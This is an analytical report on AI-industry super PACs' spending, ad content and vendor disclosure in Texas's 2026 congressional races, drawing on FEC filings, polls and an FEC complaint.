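The Texas Tribune links the absence of AI from the Texas ads to polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres in their communities. The newspaper quotes nobody from American Mission confirming this explanation, but the polls from those months make it plausible.

| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | More than half of Americans believed AI poses a high risk to society |
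| Gallup | September 2025 | 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety and data security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" |
| Pew Research Center | November 2025 | Almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life |
| Marist University | 2–4 March 2026 | 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms |

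Pew's November result, which Gold cited in the story about the two ads, matters most for Texas because it showed that concern about AI was about the same in both parties. If only Democrats had been worried, American Mission could have talked about AI freely in a Republican primary. Weigel was already writing about bipartisan anger at AI before the ads came out, so the network's strategists almost certainly knew about it.

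Gallup's 80 percent finding is less of a problem for Leading the Future than it looks. The wording Gold quotes does not specify whether the federal government or the states should make the rules, and the network says it wants national rules. Its ad against Bores shows how it could have argued for them to people who wanted safety. The poll result did make it risky to promise less regulation, which was closer to what Steinmann and many other Republicans were offering.

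The Marist poll, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, began the day before the Texas primary. It covered fake or machine-made political content, not AI law, but it may help explain why a consultant would leave the term "AI" out of a political ad.

These are national polls of adults, and Republican primary voters in Texas are a much smaller group. The polls also did not measure whether AI would change anyone's vote. People can dislike a technology and still choose a candidate because of the border or Trump's endorsement.

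The network also kept advertising about AI elsewhere. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, planned "issue-oriented ads" to promote the industry's agenda in Congress and the states. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the network and the nonprofit were trying to persuade voters of AI's economic benefits. So the network believed it could win people over on AI, but it left that argument out of its ads for Texas candidates. Any unpopular ad wastes some money, but one supporting a candidate may also lose that candidate votes.

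Voters who saw ads from both groups would have had trouble connecting the argument about AI with the people paying for it, because Build American AI, which made that argument, keeps its donors secret. American Mission's donors are public, but its Texas ads did not talk about AI.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge in October 2026 that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. If Claypool is right, the network probably feared a backlash less when American Mission made the Gober ad than it did later. It may have known that AI was unpopular without realising how unpopular it would be by the autumn.

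### Why the rival network also left it out

Public First Action should have had less reason to avoid the subject, since it wanted the sort of safeguards most people in Gallup's poll supported. In February 2026 it told Axios that AI policy should be a standard campaign topic. The group planned to send candidates a questionnaire about transparency, protecting children, the effects on workers and the balance between state and federal power, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

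Its allies' Texas ads did little to bring this about. Defending Our Values PAC ran an ad for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, and Jobs and Democracy PAC ran one for the Democrat Colin Allred. Koltai found that neither ad mentioned AI, and that both the network and its rival ran ads supporting or criticising Trump depending on the audience.

The omission is especially strange in Allred's race, because the candidates themselves were arguing about AI. The Texas Tribune describes a chatbot on his campaign site that took the form of his six-month-old puppy and ran on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One of its suggested questions was about his plans for AI, and its answer included a federal framework that would not override state rules. His runoff opponent, Representative Julie Johnson, accused the chatbot of spreading misinformation about his record and said it raised concerns about how he would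 approach AI in Congress.

The pattern was much the same outside Texas. *'I got crushed'*, a June 2026 *Los Angeles Times* article by Wieder, found that both networks had largely avoided mentioning AI in their ads. An ad for Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, quoted Trump as saying that she "will never let you down". A super PAC in the Public First network spent more than $950,000 supporting her. When Wieder asked why, the group instead cited AI regulation, describing Maloy as "someone who's worked the issue".

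The ads probably left out AI because consultants for both networks thought other subjects would win more votes. In a Republican primary, Trump's approval helped a candidate more than any position on AI. As late as July, Axios reported that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Distrust of AI does not easily explain the omission, since a promise to regulate the industry would have appealed to distrustful voters.

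Another possible reason is that both networks had something to lose by drawing attention to themselves. Public First Action also takes money from an AI company, and an ad calling for AI safeguards might have led voters to ask who was paying for it. A candidate could exploit this, as Bores did when he responded to Think Big's ad by mocking "AI billionaires". In Texas, Ben Bius used a similar line against Gober even though the ad there didn't mention AI.

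But Public First did discuss AI when it thought the subject would help. In Tennessee, Public First Action ran an ad supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn's child safety bill and her TRUMP America AI Act, a bill to turn the president's call for national AI rules into law. In Manhattan, its network told voters that Bores, a computer engineer, had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be". The Tennessee ad is the better comparison for Texas because it shows that a group could raise AI with Republicans by linking it to children and Trump. American Mission could similarly have promised that Gober would support the president's plan for a single national rulebook, but it must have thought this would add little or do some harm.

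By the autumn of 2026, the greater worry was that mentioning AI would cause a backlash. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported in late October on a $4 million Democratic ad campaign that used anxiety about AI against Republican incumbents in four swing House districts. Nobody was doing this on a comparable scale in the 10th District in December 2025. For the Gober ad, then, voters' other priorities probably mattered more than fear of a backlash, though both were reasons to leave out AI.

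### The White House's complaint

Trump's circle had its own objection to Leading the Future, which may have influenced the tone of the Gober ad. In October 2025 a person "familiar with Trump's thinking" complained to NBC News about the network's plan to help candidates from both parties. In remarks quoted by Popular Information, the source said that AI had "no better ally than President Trump" and that it was "inexplicable" for a company to put midterm money behind "a Schumer-operative" who was working to elect Democrats. The source evidently meant Vlasto, Schumer's former aide. "It's a slap in the face," the source added, "and the White House has definitely taken notice."

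The article suggests that the warning was working, and cites the two December ads as evidence. One supported a Republican in language that Trump would have liked, and the other attacked a Democrat. These first ads would have reassured an angry White House.

The timing fits this explanation, but the evidence is thin. The complaint came from one anonymous person, and nobody at the network is quoted saying it changed the plan. American Mission also had an ordinary reason to praise Trump, because almost every candidate in the Texas Republican primaries was doing so. If the network was trying to placate the White House, it did not keep this up for long. By February it was supporting two Democrats in Illinois, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, and in May it endorsed three more Democrats, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

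The complaint may have affected the ad's tone, but it doesn't explain well why the ad left out AI. Trump favoured the AI industry and shared its dislike of state AI laws. Two days before the ad came out, he had promised to act against those laws. An ad that praised his AI policy would have pleased the White House at least as much as one that called Gober a "MAGA warrior".

### Were the ads misleading?

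Critics complain that American Mission hid its ties to the AI industry, but they do not accuse it of lying about Gober. The Texas Tribune wrote that the AI super PACs had "shrouded their connections to the industry" with generic names and ads on other subjects. An affiliate of Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, has gone further. It runs AI Money Watch, a website that lists the candidates Leading the Future supports, and its adviser on AI policy, Colin McGlynn, said the site "cuts through the dark money blizzard". The term "dark money" fits Build American AI, but it doesn't fit American Mission very well. The network's super PACs file public reports with the FEC, which AI Money Watch relies on, so their part of the money is traceable.

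Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traces the AI industry's tactics and many of its personnel to the crypto industry's earlier campaign. The usual defence of these tactics is that political groups have always campaigned on whatever voters care about. A group that opposes a candidate over taxes may well run ads about crime, and no law forbids it. Leading the Future can also point out that it has said publicly that it wants a national framework, as Vlasto did to Axios in May.

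This answers the charge of secrecy well, but it was less help to the voters who saw the ads. Vlasto was speaking to Axios, which many political professionals read. A viewer in the 10th District would have had to trace American Mission to Leading the Future and then read about the network's position on state laws to learn the same thing. Few people do that after seeing a television ad. The long history of the practice shows that American Mission was not unusually devious, but it doesn't show that voters had the information they needed to judge its advice.

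How much this matters depends on the voter. Someone who wanted a loyal Trump supporter and had no opinion about AI got an accurate enough picture of Gober. But some conservatives in this race, including Bius, liked Trump and wanted Texas to make its own AI laws. A voter with those views did not learn from the ads that their sponsor disagreed about who should make AI laws.

Leaving AI out of the ads also helped Gober avoid some questions about AI policy. Think Big's ad started a public argument about the RAISE Act, and Bores defended his bill in an online video within days. If American Mission had said in Texas that it wanted federal law to override state AI laws, reporters and opponents would have had an obvious reason to ask Gober whether he agreed. Instead, he could answer CNN in general terms about innovation and global competition, without committing to a position on preemption.

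## How much did American Mission spend in Texas?

American Mission reported spending $1.97 million on four Texas candidates between December 2025 and March 2026. It reported another $202,539 in support of Nathaniel Moran in the general election, for a total of about $2.17 million. More than a third of that total went to supporting Chris Gober.

| Candidate | Stage | Dates of purchases | Sum | Running total |
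|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober | March primary | 12 and 16 December, 20 and 21 January | $747,550 | $747,550 |
| Jessica Steinmann | March primary | 20 February | $511,025 | $1,258,575 |
| Jace Yarbrough | Day after the primary | 4 March | $129,367 | $1,387,942 |
| Tom Sell | Runoff | 9 and 11 March | $578,986 | $1,966,928 |
| Nathaniel Moran | General election | Probably after 22 June | $202,539 | $2,169,467 |

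The sums come from Transformer, whose tracker collects FEC filings every six hours and replaces old figures when a committee amends a filing, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Campaign Legal Center made its own list from FEC records for its complaint. That list gives the purpose of each payment where Transformer's gives the candidate. Both lists include all nine Texas purchases up to March, with the same dates and amounts. This makes a copying error very unlikely, but it can't show that American Mission reported everything, because both lists depend on its own filings.

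It is less certain who paid for Moran's ads. Transformer's Texas summary attributes the spending to "pro-innovation" super PACs without naming one. But American Mission made every "pro-innovation" purchase for a Republican in Transformer's log of spending through March, so it almost certainly paid for Moran's ads too. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned online tracker critical of the industry, has no entry for Moran in a log that runs to 22 June, so the spending probably came later.

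Texas was American Mission's main target early in the year. By late April the super PAC had spent $4.12 million on independent expenditures nationwide, 48 percent of it in Texas. It then moved on to Georgia, Montana and other states. The Texas money is between a fifth and a quarter of the $9.3 million that Citation Needed has counted in support for Republicans from the network.

### What it bought, and when

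On 12 December, two days after the Gober ad came out, American Mission reported $235,000 for placing media. A separate payment of $8,525 for production followed on 16 December. If that was the full cost of making the ad, nearly all the money went on showing it.

American Mission reported no more spending on Gober until 20 January, when it spent $354,025 on producing and placing ads. The next day it spent $150,000 on digital ads and text messages. These purchases, made after Trump endorsed Gober, account for two-thirds of its spending on Gober. It reported no further purchases for him in the six weeks before the primary, although the ads it had already bought may have run for some of that time.

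For Steinmann, American Mission made a single purchase of $511,025 on 20 February, 11 days before the vote. It spent similar amounts on other candidates, with two January purchases for Gober totaling $504,025 and $509,067 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina. In Illinois, Think Big made four purchases of $555,568 each, two for Jesse Jackson Jr. and two for Melissa Bean. The network seems to have had a standard budget of about half a million dollars per race, which it added to in some races. The figures would probably have varied more if it had based them on each race's needs, such as the price of local airtime or the strength of the opponents.

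Both purchases for Yarbrough are dated 4 March, the day after the primary. American Mission was probably preparing for a runoff, which never took place because his opponent, Ryan Binkley, withdrew on 17 March (Birenbaum 2026, *Jace Yarbrough is GOP nominee in North Texas congressional district*). The date on a filing isn't always the day an ad first appeared, so some of the money may have paid for ads that ran before the vote. Even so, the spending probably did little for him in the first round.

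Yarbrough's total may also be too high, because American Mission may have reported one purchase twice. It reported $68,946 for placing and producing ads and $60,421 for placement alone. The difference is $8,525, exactly the amount of the production payment in December. The super PAC more likely bought the same amount of airtime twice and paid for production once, since an amended filing would have corrected a duplicate and Transformer still counted both payments after the race was over. If one payment was a duplicate, Yarbrough received only $68,946.

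American Mission began spending on Sell six days after the first round. It reported $301,350 on 9 March and $277,636 on 11 March for ads and text messages, and nothing else before the runoff on 26 May. The Texas Tribune described his ad as biographical and noted that it didn't mention AI either.

### Why the published figures differ

American Mission reported to the FEC that it spent a total of $747,550 on Gober, including production and text messages. The Texas Tribune's figure of $372,000 for the Gober ad is about half that because it covers only the cost of airing the ad across the district, as estimated by AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising.

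The filings don't show exactly where the other $375,000 went. They list only $8,525 as production alone, and American Mission combined several services in each of its two larger January entries. Some of the money may have paid for other versions of the ad, or for online ads that AdImpact didn't count. Firms that buy airtime also commonly keep a commission, which would appear in a committee's payments but not in an estimate of the airtime.

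Fox News reported in early April that Leading the Future had spent a combined $1.4 million on Gober, Steinmann, Yarbrough and Sell. The correct total was $1.97 million, including $1.39 million on the first three. American Mission had reported its spending on Sell almost four weeks before the Fox report, but Fox probably added his name to a total from before 9 March. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) gives rounded figures of $750,000 for Gober and $500,000 for Steinmann.

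In March, *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an early version of the unsigned tracker, put American Mission's support for Gober at $991,000, which was much too high. The later version gives $748,000. The difference matches the group's two December purchases for him, which together came to $243,525, so the early version evidently counted them twice. The mistake is easy to make with FEC data, because committees report large independent expenditures in quick notices and again in their regular reports.

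The hardest figure to explain is the $5 million in a Punchbowl News headline of 23 February, "Pro-AI Network to Spend $5M in Texas GOP Primaries". Campaign Legal Center cites the article in its complaint. American Mission had reported spending $1.26 million in Texas by then. Its total reached $1.97 million by the runoff, 39 percent of the sum in the headline.

American Mission could have spent more, since it still had almost $5.9 million in late April. The network also kept similar promises elsewhere. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, it pledged $500,000 for Clay Fuller, a Republican in a special election in Georgia, and spent about $687,000. It told Fox News it would spend $1.5 million on three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, and by 25 May it had spent more than $1.8 million on the Georgia and Montana candidates alone.

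American Mission may have had fewer runoffs to pay for in Texas than it expected. Gober and Steinmann won without runoffs and Yarbrough's opponent withdrew, so only Sell still needed help. But the network usually spends half a million dollars per race, so three more runoffs would have cost about $1.5 million, half of the missing $3 million. The $5 million may also have included issue ads by Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which would not count as American Mission's independent expenditures. Or the network may have announced a high figure to discourage opponents. No FEC filing shows which explanation is right, and the $5 million should not be treated as money American Mission spent.

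### How much of the candidates' advertising was this?

American Mission paid for nearly half of all advertising for Gober during the primary, according to AdImpact figures reported by The Texas Tribune. If the $372,000 covers all the American Mission ads that AdImpact found, the total for Gober, including ads from his own campaign and any other groups, was probably between $760,000 and $830,000.

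The $747,550 in American Mission's FEC filings includes costs that AdImpact leaves out, so it can't be compared with AdImpact's total for all advertisers. The two amounts are close, but that doesn't mean American Mission paid for almost everything. AdImpact counts ads on television, radio and digital platforms but not mail or door-to-door canvassing, so "nearly half" describes Gober's advertising, not his whole campaign.

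American Mission's spending was even more dominant in Sell's runoff. About two weeks before the vote, AdImpact had found less than $200,000 in advertising by Sell's own campaign and less than $5,000 by Abraham Enriquez's. American Mission had reported spending nearly three times as much as Sell's campaign and more than a hundred times as much as Enriquez's. Its figure includes text messages, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. Another super PAC, Conservatives for American Excellence, spent more than $40,000 on mail for Sell.

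This was an extreme case of a statewide trend. Outside groups paid for 89 percent of the nearly $4.6 million in television, digital and radio ads in Texas's congressional runoffs, compared with 68 percent in 2024 and 29 percent in 2020. Protect Progress, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent about $2.15 million on one Houston Democrat, Representative Christian Menefee, which is more than American Mission spent on its four candidates in the primaries and runoffs combined.

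### The rival network spent more in the end

The Public First network spent about $2.89 million in Texas over the whole election cycle. Just over half, $1.49 million, supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz. Another $1.0 million went to the race of Alex Mealer, also a Republican, including $98,042 for attacks on her runoff opponent, Briscoe Cain. The network spent $399,676 supporting the Democrat Colin Allred.

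| Up to | American Mission | Public First network | American Mission's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, 3 March | $1.26m | $0.86m | 59% |
| Mid-March | $1.97m | $0.86m | 70% |
| Runoff, 26 May | $1.97m | $2.60m | 43% |
| November election | $2.17m | $2.89m | 43% |

The Texas Tribune wrote that American Mission accounted for "more than three quarters" of AI-related super PAC spending in the state's congressional races through mid-March, but the share is about 70 percent by the newspaper's own figures for the seven candidates. Leaving out the $234,000 spent on Mealer would raise the share to 76 percent, so the newspaper may have overlooked her, but it did not publish its calculation. Either way, the statement was out of date by the runoff.

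The balance changed because the Public First network's candidates De La Cruz, Mealer and Allred all went to runoffs, while American Mission had only Sell to support and had bought his ads by 11 March. Defending Our Values PAC, the Public First network's Republican arm, spent almost $480,000 on De La Cruz before the primary, more than $560,000 on his runoff by the middle of May, and roughly $450,000 more in the last two weeks. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, spent about $150,000 on Allred in February and bought $250,000 in digital ads for him in mid-May.

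Spending in support of Mealer had reached about $610,000 by the runoff, according to the unsigned tracker. Transformer's final figure is $904,612, so Defending Our Values PAC must have spent about $295,000 more on her after the runoff. American Mission seems to have spent nothing on Gober, Steinmann, Yarbrough or Sell in the general election, since Transformer's final totals for them are the same as in March.

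The two networks never backed opposing candidates in a Texas congressional race. Transformer lists eight House districts in the state with spending by AI super PACs, and none of them received money from both networks. A larger total for Public First therefore did not make any of American Mission's Texas races harder. Elsewhere, the networks opposed each other over Alex Bores in New York but supported the same Republican Senate candidate, Kevin Hern, in Oklahoma.

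These figures cover independent expenditures in federal races, so they leave out some of the AI industry's political spending in Texas. In May, Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states, including Texas. Build American AI was to support them through "paid awareness campaigns", but the network did not disclose the cost. A super PAC backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state-level primaries, almost as much as American Mission spent on Gober and Steinmann.

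## Who was paid for the ads, and was that properly disclosed?

The super PAC American Mission told the FEC that it paid one company, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, for all of its advertising in the Texas primaries and runoff. The company's address is a rented mailbox in Reno, Nevada. American Mission's reports do not include the names of the people who filmed the ads, bought the airtime and sent the text messages. Campaign Legal Center alleges that leaving them out broke federal law. The FEC has not ruled on the allegation, and as of 7 December 2026 it did not have enough commissioners to do so.

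### What a super PAC must disclose

Federal law requires a super PAC's ad to state who paid for it and that no candidate authorised it. The ad must also give the group's street address, phone number or website, and a television ad must include a spoken statement that the group is responsible for the content. A viewer in the 10th District could learn American Mission's name from the Gober ad and look it up. The disclaimer does not have to name the group's donors or the company that made the ad.

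The FEC's website has more detail. A super PAC that spends $10,000 or more on a race must file a notice within 48 hours after the ad appears. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline shortens to 24 hours. The committee's regular reports also include its overhead costs.

Each notice has spaces for the payee's name and address, the purpose, the amount, the candidate and whether the sponsor supports or opposes that candidate. It also has separate dates for the payment and the ad's release. In a notice that American Mission filed on 3 April for a special election in Georgia, the payment is dated 31 March and the release 2 April.

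The sponsor must also mark which election the money was for. Citation Needed lists both of American Mission's payments for Jace Yarbrough under the runoff, which suggests the super PAC marked them that way.

### One purchase as an example

American Mission made only one purchase in Jessica Steinmann's race. The lists from Campaign Legal Center (2026) and Transformer together show that on 20 February it reported $511,025 to Summit Ridge for "Media Placement/Media Production" in support of Steinmann.

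Before the primary, voters could have learned from the FEC's website that American Mission had spent more than half a million dollars supporting Steinmann, and could have traced the money to its donors.

The ad money can be traced only as far as Summit Ridge. The purpose line combines placement and production, so it doesn't show how much went to television stations and how much to the people who made the ad. Summit Ridge had no website, and its address, "Suite 405 PMB 1141" on Mae Anne Avenue, belongs to the Ridgeview Mail Center.

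Television stations' records of political ad sales might have identified who bought Steinmann's airtime, but not who produced the ad. Stations must post these records in an online file run by the Federal Communications Commission, and the records often name the agency that placed the order. Campaign Legal Center's complaint cites none of them, although they could have supported or weakened its case.

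### Summit Ridge and its twin

Campaign Legal Center's appendix lists 21 payments from American Mission to Summit Ridge between December 2025 and April 2026, including nine for Texas races.

| Date | Candidate | Purpose reported | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | Chris Gober | Media placement | $235,000 |
| 16 December | Chris Gober | Media production | $8,525 |
| 20 January | Chris Gober | Media placement and production | $354,025 |
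| 21 January | Chris Gober | Digital media placement and production, text messages | $150,000 |
| 20 February | Jessica Steinmann | Media placement and production | $511,025 |
| 4 March | Jace Yarbrough | Media placement and production | $68,946 |
| 4 March | Jace Yarbrough | Media placement | $60,421 |
| 9 March | Tom Sell | Media placement and production, text messages | $301,350 |
| 11 March | Tom Sell | Media placement | $277,636 |

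The complaint gives two figures for American Mission's total payments to Summit Ridge. In the introduction, Campaign Legal Center puts them at $4,152,882, or 94.4 percent of American Mission's $4,366,188 in spending. Later it gives $4,123,003 and the same percentage, which is correct only for this smaller sum. The smaller sum covers only independent expenditures. The larger one also includes $29,879 in overheads, such as website services, and is 95.1 percent of the spending. American Mission paid the remaining amount, about $213,000, to others, but none of it was for independent expenditures.

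Summit Ridge registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, six weeks before American Mission's first payment for Gober. Campaign Legal Center found no other federal committee that had paid the company. The company's only other known client was American Mission Florida, the network's committee in that state, which had otherwise paid only a bank.

Think Big, the network's arm for Democrats, had a nearly identical arrangement. It paid 96.8 percent of its money to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, which was also registered in Delaware on 30 October and also used a rented mailbox in Nevada. Lantern had no website and no other known client.

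Many of the payments to both companies end in $25, a pattern Campaign Legal Center does not mention. Examples include $354,025 and $511,025 to Summit Ridge and $266,025 and $170,025 to Lantern. Think Big once reported a separate $25 "payment processing fee". The two companies may have added the same bank charge to round bills, which would fit a shared bookkeeper. But such charges are common, and two unrelated firms could both have passed one on.

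### When a committee must look behind its vendor

Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. American Mission reported these details for its payments to Summit Ridge. The dispute is over whether it also had to name the firms that Summit Ridge paid, known as sub-vendors.

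A committee usually does not have to report what its vendors pay others. In 1983 the FEC advised Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it need not list what its media consultant paid others while carrying out its contract. The FEC relied on several facts about their relationship. The consultant was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it. The two had negotiated at arm's length, each looking after its own interests. The consultant did not have to devote its "full efforts" to the campaign and expected to have other clients.

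The FEC narrowed this exemption in later cases. As Campaign Legal Center reads them, a committee must name the sub-vendors if its vendor is not at arm's length, if the payments are unrelated to the vendor's contract, or if the vendor merely passes the money along. The complaint relies mainly on the first and third conditions.

Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge fails the Mondale test because it works only for the Leading the Future network and shows no sign of seeking other customers. It also argues that real negotiation was impossible between a super PAC that bought all its ads from one company and a company that depended on that super PAC to exist. It infers from the matching registrations that people associated with the network "almost certainly had a hand in creating and operating" both companies. It concludes that the companies are extensions of the super PACs, which should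 therefore have named the firms that did the work.

The evidence on clients is strong. Summit Ridge had received more than $4 million in five months without having a public phone number, which would be odd for a company looking for business. The matching registrations are also unlikely to be a coincidence, but they connect Summit Ridge to Lantern more directly than they connect either company to the super PACs. An outside consultant could have set up both companies to keep the Republican and Democratic work separate. Campaign Legal Center acknowledges that the public record does not show whether either company has its own officers or employees.

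Its argument about the range of services is stronger against Think Big. Lantern was paid for polling, research, direct mail, television, print, texting and management consulting, a combination few firms would offer, let alone a new one. Nearly all of Summit Ridge's money was for making ads, placing them and sending texts, which a single media firm could plausibly do. The strangest item on Summit Ridge's list is a $2,500 "bank fee" in January, which looks more like an expense of the super PAC than a service from an advertising firm, but it is a tiny part of the total.

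Campaign Legal Center is asking the FEC to find "reason to believe" that American Mission and Think Big broke the law. That is the threshold for opening an investigation, and it doesn't require proof. The FEC could then obtain the contracts and bank records that would settle who ran Summit Ridge and what it did. Campaign Legal Center also wants civil penalties and an injunction against future violations.

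### How similar cases ended

Campaign Legal Center cites three main cases in which the FEC acted against a campaign for hiding payments behind a vendor. All three ended in conciliation agreements, which are negotiated settlements.

The case closest to the Texas facts involved Steve Stockman, whose campaign paid a company called Political Won Stop. A campaign official had started the company, and it worked largely for Stockman out of his campaign headquarters. The FEC decided that the two were not separate enough for the Mondale exemption to apply. Like Political Won Stop, Summit Ridge has almost no other business, but nobody has shown that an American Mission official owned it or worked there.

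The second case had a clearer motive. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, paid for automated phone calls through his main media vendor, which had played no part in them. He admitted he did this because he did not want voters to connect him with the firm that made the calls, which had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. American Mission has made no such admission, and Campaign Legal Center does not identify any firm that the super PAC was trying to hide.

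In the third, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator, Kent Sorenson, for his support. The FEC concluded that the campaign should have named Sorenson as the true recipient because he had not worked for the vendor or taken direction from it. The FEC's lawyers also noted that the vendor's only principal held a position in the campaign.

These cases support the legal principle better than they support the claim about American Mission. In each, the FEC had evidence of who ran the vendor or who ended up with the money. Campaign Legal Center is an outsider and has mostly inferred both. However, the FEC gathered some of its evidence only after it began looking into the cases.

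The case most like this one in scale had the opposite outcome. In July 2020, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint against Donald Trump's re-election campaign and one of its fundraising committees. According to Kim and Steakin (2020), in *Trump campaign accused of using 'pass-through' vendors to obscure $170 million*, the complaint alleged that the campaign had paid two firms linked to its leadership without naming the final recipients. By the time Campaign Legal Center (2022) sued the FEC over its handling of the case, the sum in dispute had grown to more than $750 million. The lawsuit described one of the firms, American Made Media Consultants, as apparently created and controlled by campaign officials.

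That is a closer link than anyone has established between American Mission and Summit Ridge, and the complaint still failed. Three Republican commissioners voted to dismiss it, which was enough to stop it because the six-seat FEC needs four votes to pursue a case. In their written reasons, they argued that a committee must report sub-vendors only when the company it pays is "merely a conduit" for someone else. Under that reading, Campaign Legal Center would have to show that Summit Ridge did little except pass on the money. Evidence that it had a single client and close ties to the network would not be enough.

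The commissioners also cited Campaign Legal Center's own 2021 petition asking the FEC to widen the rule on sub-vendors, which they treated as a sign that the existing rule was uncertain. Campaign Legal Center says both arguments are wrong, and in May 2026 it described its court challenge to the dismissal as ongoing. But American Mission could make the same two arguments and cite a recent decision in support.

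### Why the missing names could matter

Campaign Legal Center wants vendors named because a vendor that works for both a super PAC and a candidate can help them get around the ban on coordination. Reporters can compare a campaign's list of vendors with a super PAC's, but not if the super PAC's list has only one name on it. There is no evidence that American Mission shared a vendor with Gober or any other Texas candidate, but its filings don't let anyone check.

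Voters and reporters also can't see whether the network pays the people who run it, though donors may well know. The complaint does not allege that any of the Summit Ridge money went to the consulting firm of Zac Moffatt, the network's co-leader. A super PAC can legally hire a firm connected to one of its leaders at a fair price.

### No public answer and no quorum

Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) covered the complaint the day after Campaign Legal Center filed it. The network is not known to have replied publicly to the charge. That is weak evidence of anything, because people named in an FEC complaint can respond privately, and the FEC keeps those responses confidential until it closes the case.

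American Mission kept reporting its payments the same way. A notice from 10 June lists $550,701 spent on Senate candidates in Oklahoma and Alabama, all paid to Summit Ridge at the same mailbox. In late July, American Mission (2026) reported another $276,803 to the company for ads supporting Harriet Hageman in Wyoming. Its lawyers may have advised that the practice was legal. The risk was also low at the time, because the FEC could not have penalised anyone for it.

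The FEC needs four commissioners to approve enforcement and had only two, both Democrats, when the complaint arrived. It lost its quorum in April 2025, after two Republicans resigned and Trump fired the Democrat Ellen Weintraub. A third Republican, Trey Trainor, left five months later to run for Congress in Texas, but lost. Trainor was one of three commissioners who voted to dismiss the Trump complaint.

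The agency's staff kept publishing reports and asking committees about missing data, so the Texas filings were available to the public throughout. But CBS News reported in October that the agency could not enforce the law (*Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce*, 2026). In early December, Greenwood reported that more than 300 cases were waiting and that nearly a third of them were close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties (*Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026). The Texas payments will not reach that limit until the end of 2030 at the earliest.

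The FEC's vacancies may soon be filled. On 7 December, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Senate was likely to confirm two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, that evening. The campaign group Issue One published *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026) before the vote, so its optimistic headline does not show that they were confirmed.

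Even with Stow and Woodson, the FEC would have only four members, two from each party. All four would have to agree before it could investigate American Mission, so either of the new Republicans could block the case by taking the same view as the commissioners who dismissed the Trump complaint. A decision could also take a long time. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) objected that the Trump case had been pending for more than 600 days. At a similar pace, the FEC would not decide the American Mission case until early 2028, around the time of the next Texas primaries for Congress.

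## Did the spending change who won?

All five Texans whom American Mission supported won their House races in November 2026, but its spending probably didn't change who won any of them. Chris Gober avoided a runoff by fewer than a thousand votes, so the ads for him may have spared him one, but he would very likely have won the runoff too. Tom Sell's race in West Texas is harder to judge, because American Mission far outspent everyone else in his runoff and his opponent had the governor's support.

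### The results in Texas

| Candidate | March primary | May runoff | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober | 38,541 of 75,204 votes (51.2%) | Not needed | 161,425 votes (53.8%) |
| Jessica Steinmann | 42,636 of 62,740 votes (68.0%) | Not needed | 141,786 votes (53.2%) |
| Jace Yarbrough | First, with just under half | Opponent withdrew | Won |
| Tom Sell | First, with 40% | Won | Won |
| Nathaniel Moran | 80,547 votes, unopposed | Not needed | 181,987 votes (69.0%) |

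Steinmann's nearest rival, Brett Jensen, who had dropped out but remained on the ballot, took 12.6 percent of the vote. Sell won 40 percent before American Mission had spent anything on him.

The November results were closer than the districts' past votes suggested. Gober won by 7.5 points in a district that Trump would have carried by 23, and Steinmann won by 6.4. Across the state's 38 House races, Democrats received more votes than Republicans, but Republicans won 24 seats.

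The Public First network did worse in Texas. Its candidate in the 9th District, Alex Mealer, won the Republican runoff with 68 percent of the vote after gaining the support of Trump and House Republican leaders, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. She then lost to the Democrat Leticia Gutierrez by 15 points. A Democrat also won the 35th, where the network had supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz. Of the network's Texas candidates, only Colin Allred, who beat Representative Julie Johnson for the Democratic nomination in the 33rd, will go to Congress. By Transformer's figures, about 86 percent of the network's Texas money went to the races in the 9th and 35th.

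The choice of seats explains much of this difference. American Mission supported Republicans in districts that forecasters considered safe for the party. The 9th was newly drawn, and most forecasters rated it only "likely" Republican. In a good year for Democrats, the Republican lost there.

### Why a winning record proves little

A list of winners doesn't show whether the ads changed any result, because some of those candidates might have won without them. This is especially likely when the group making the list looks for front-runners. American Mission supported Moran in the general election, which he won by 38 points. His victory improved the group's record, but it's hard to believe the money changed the outcome.

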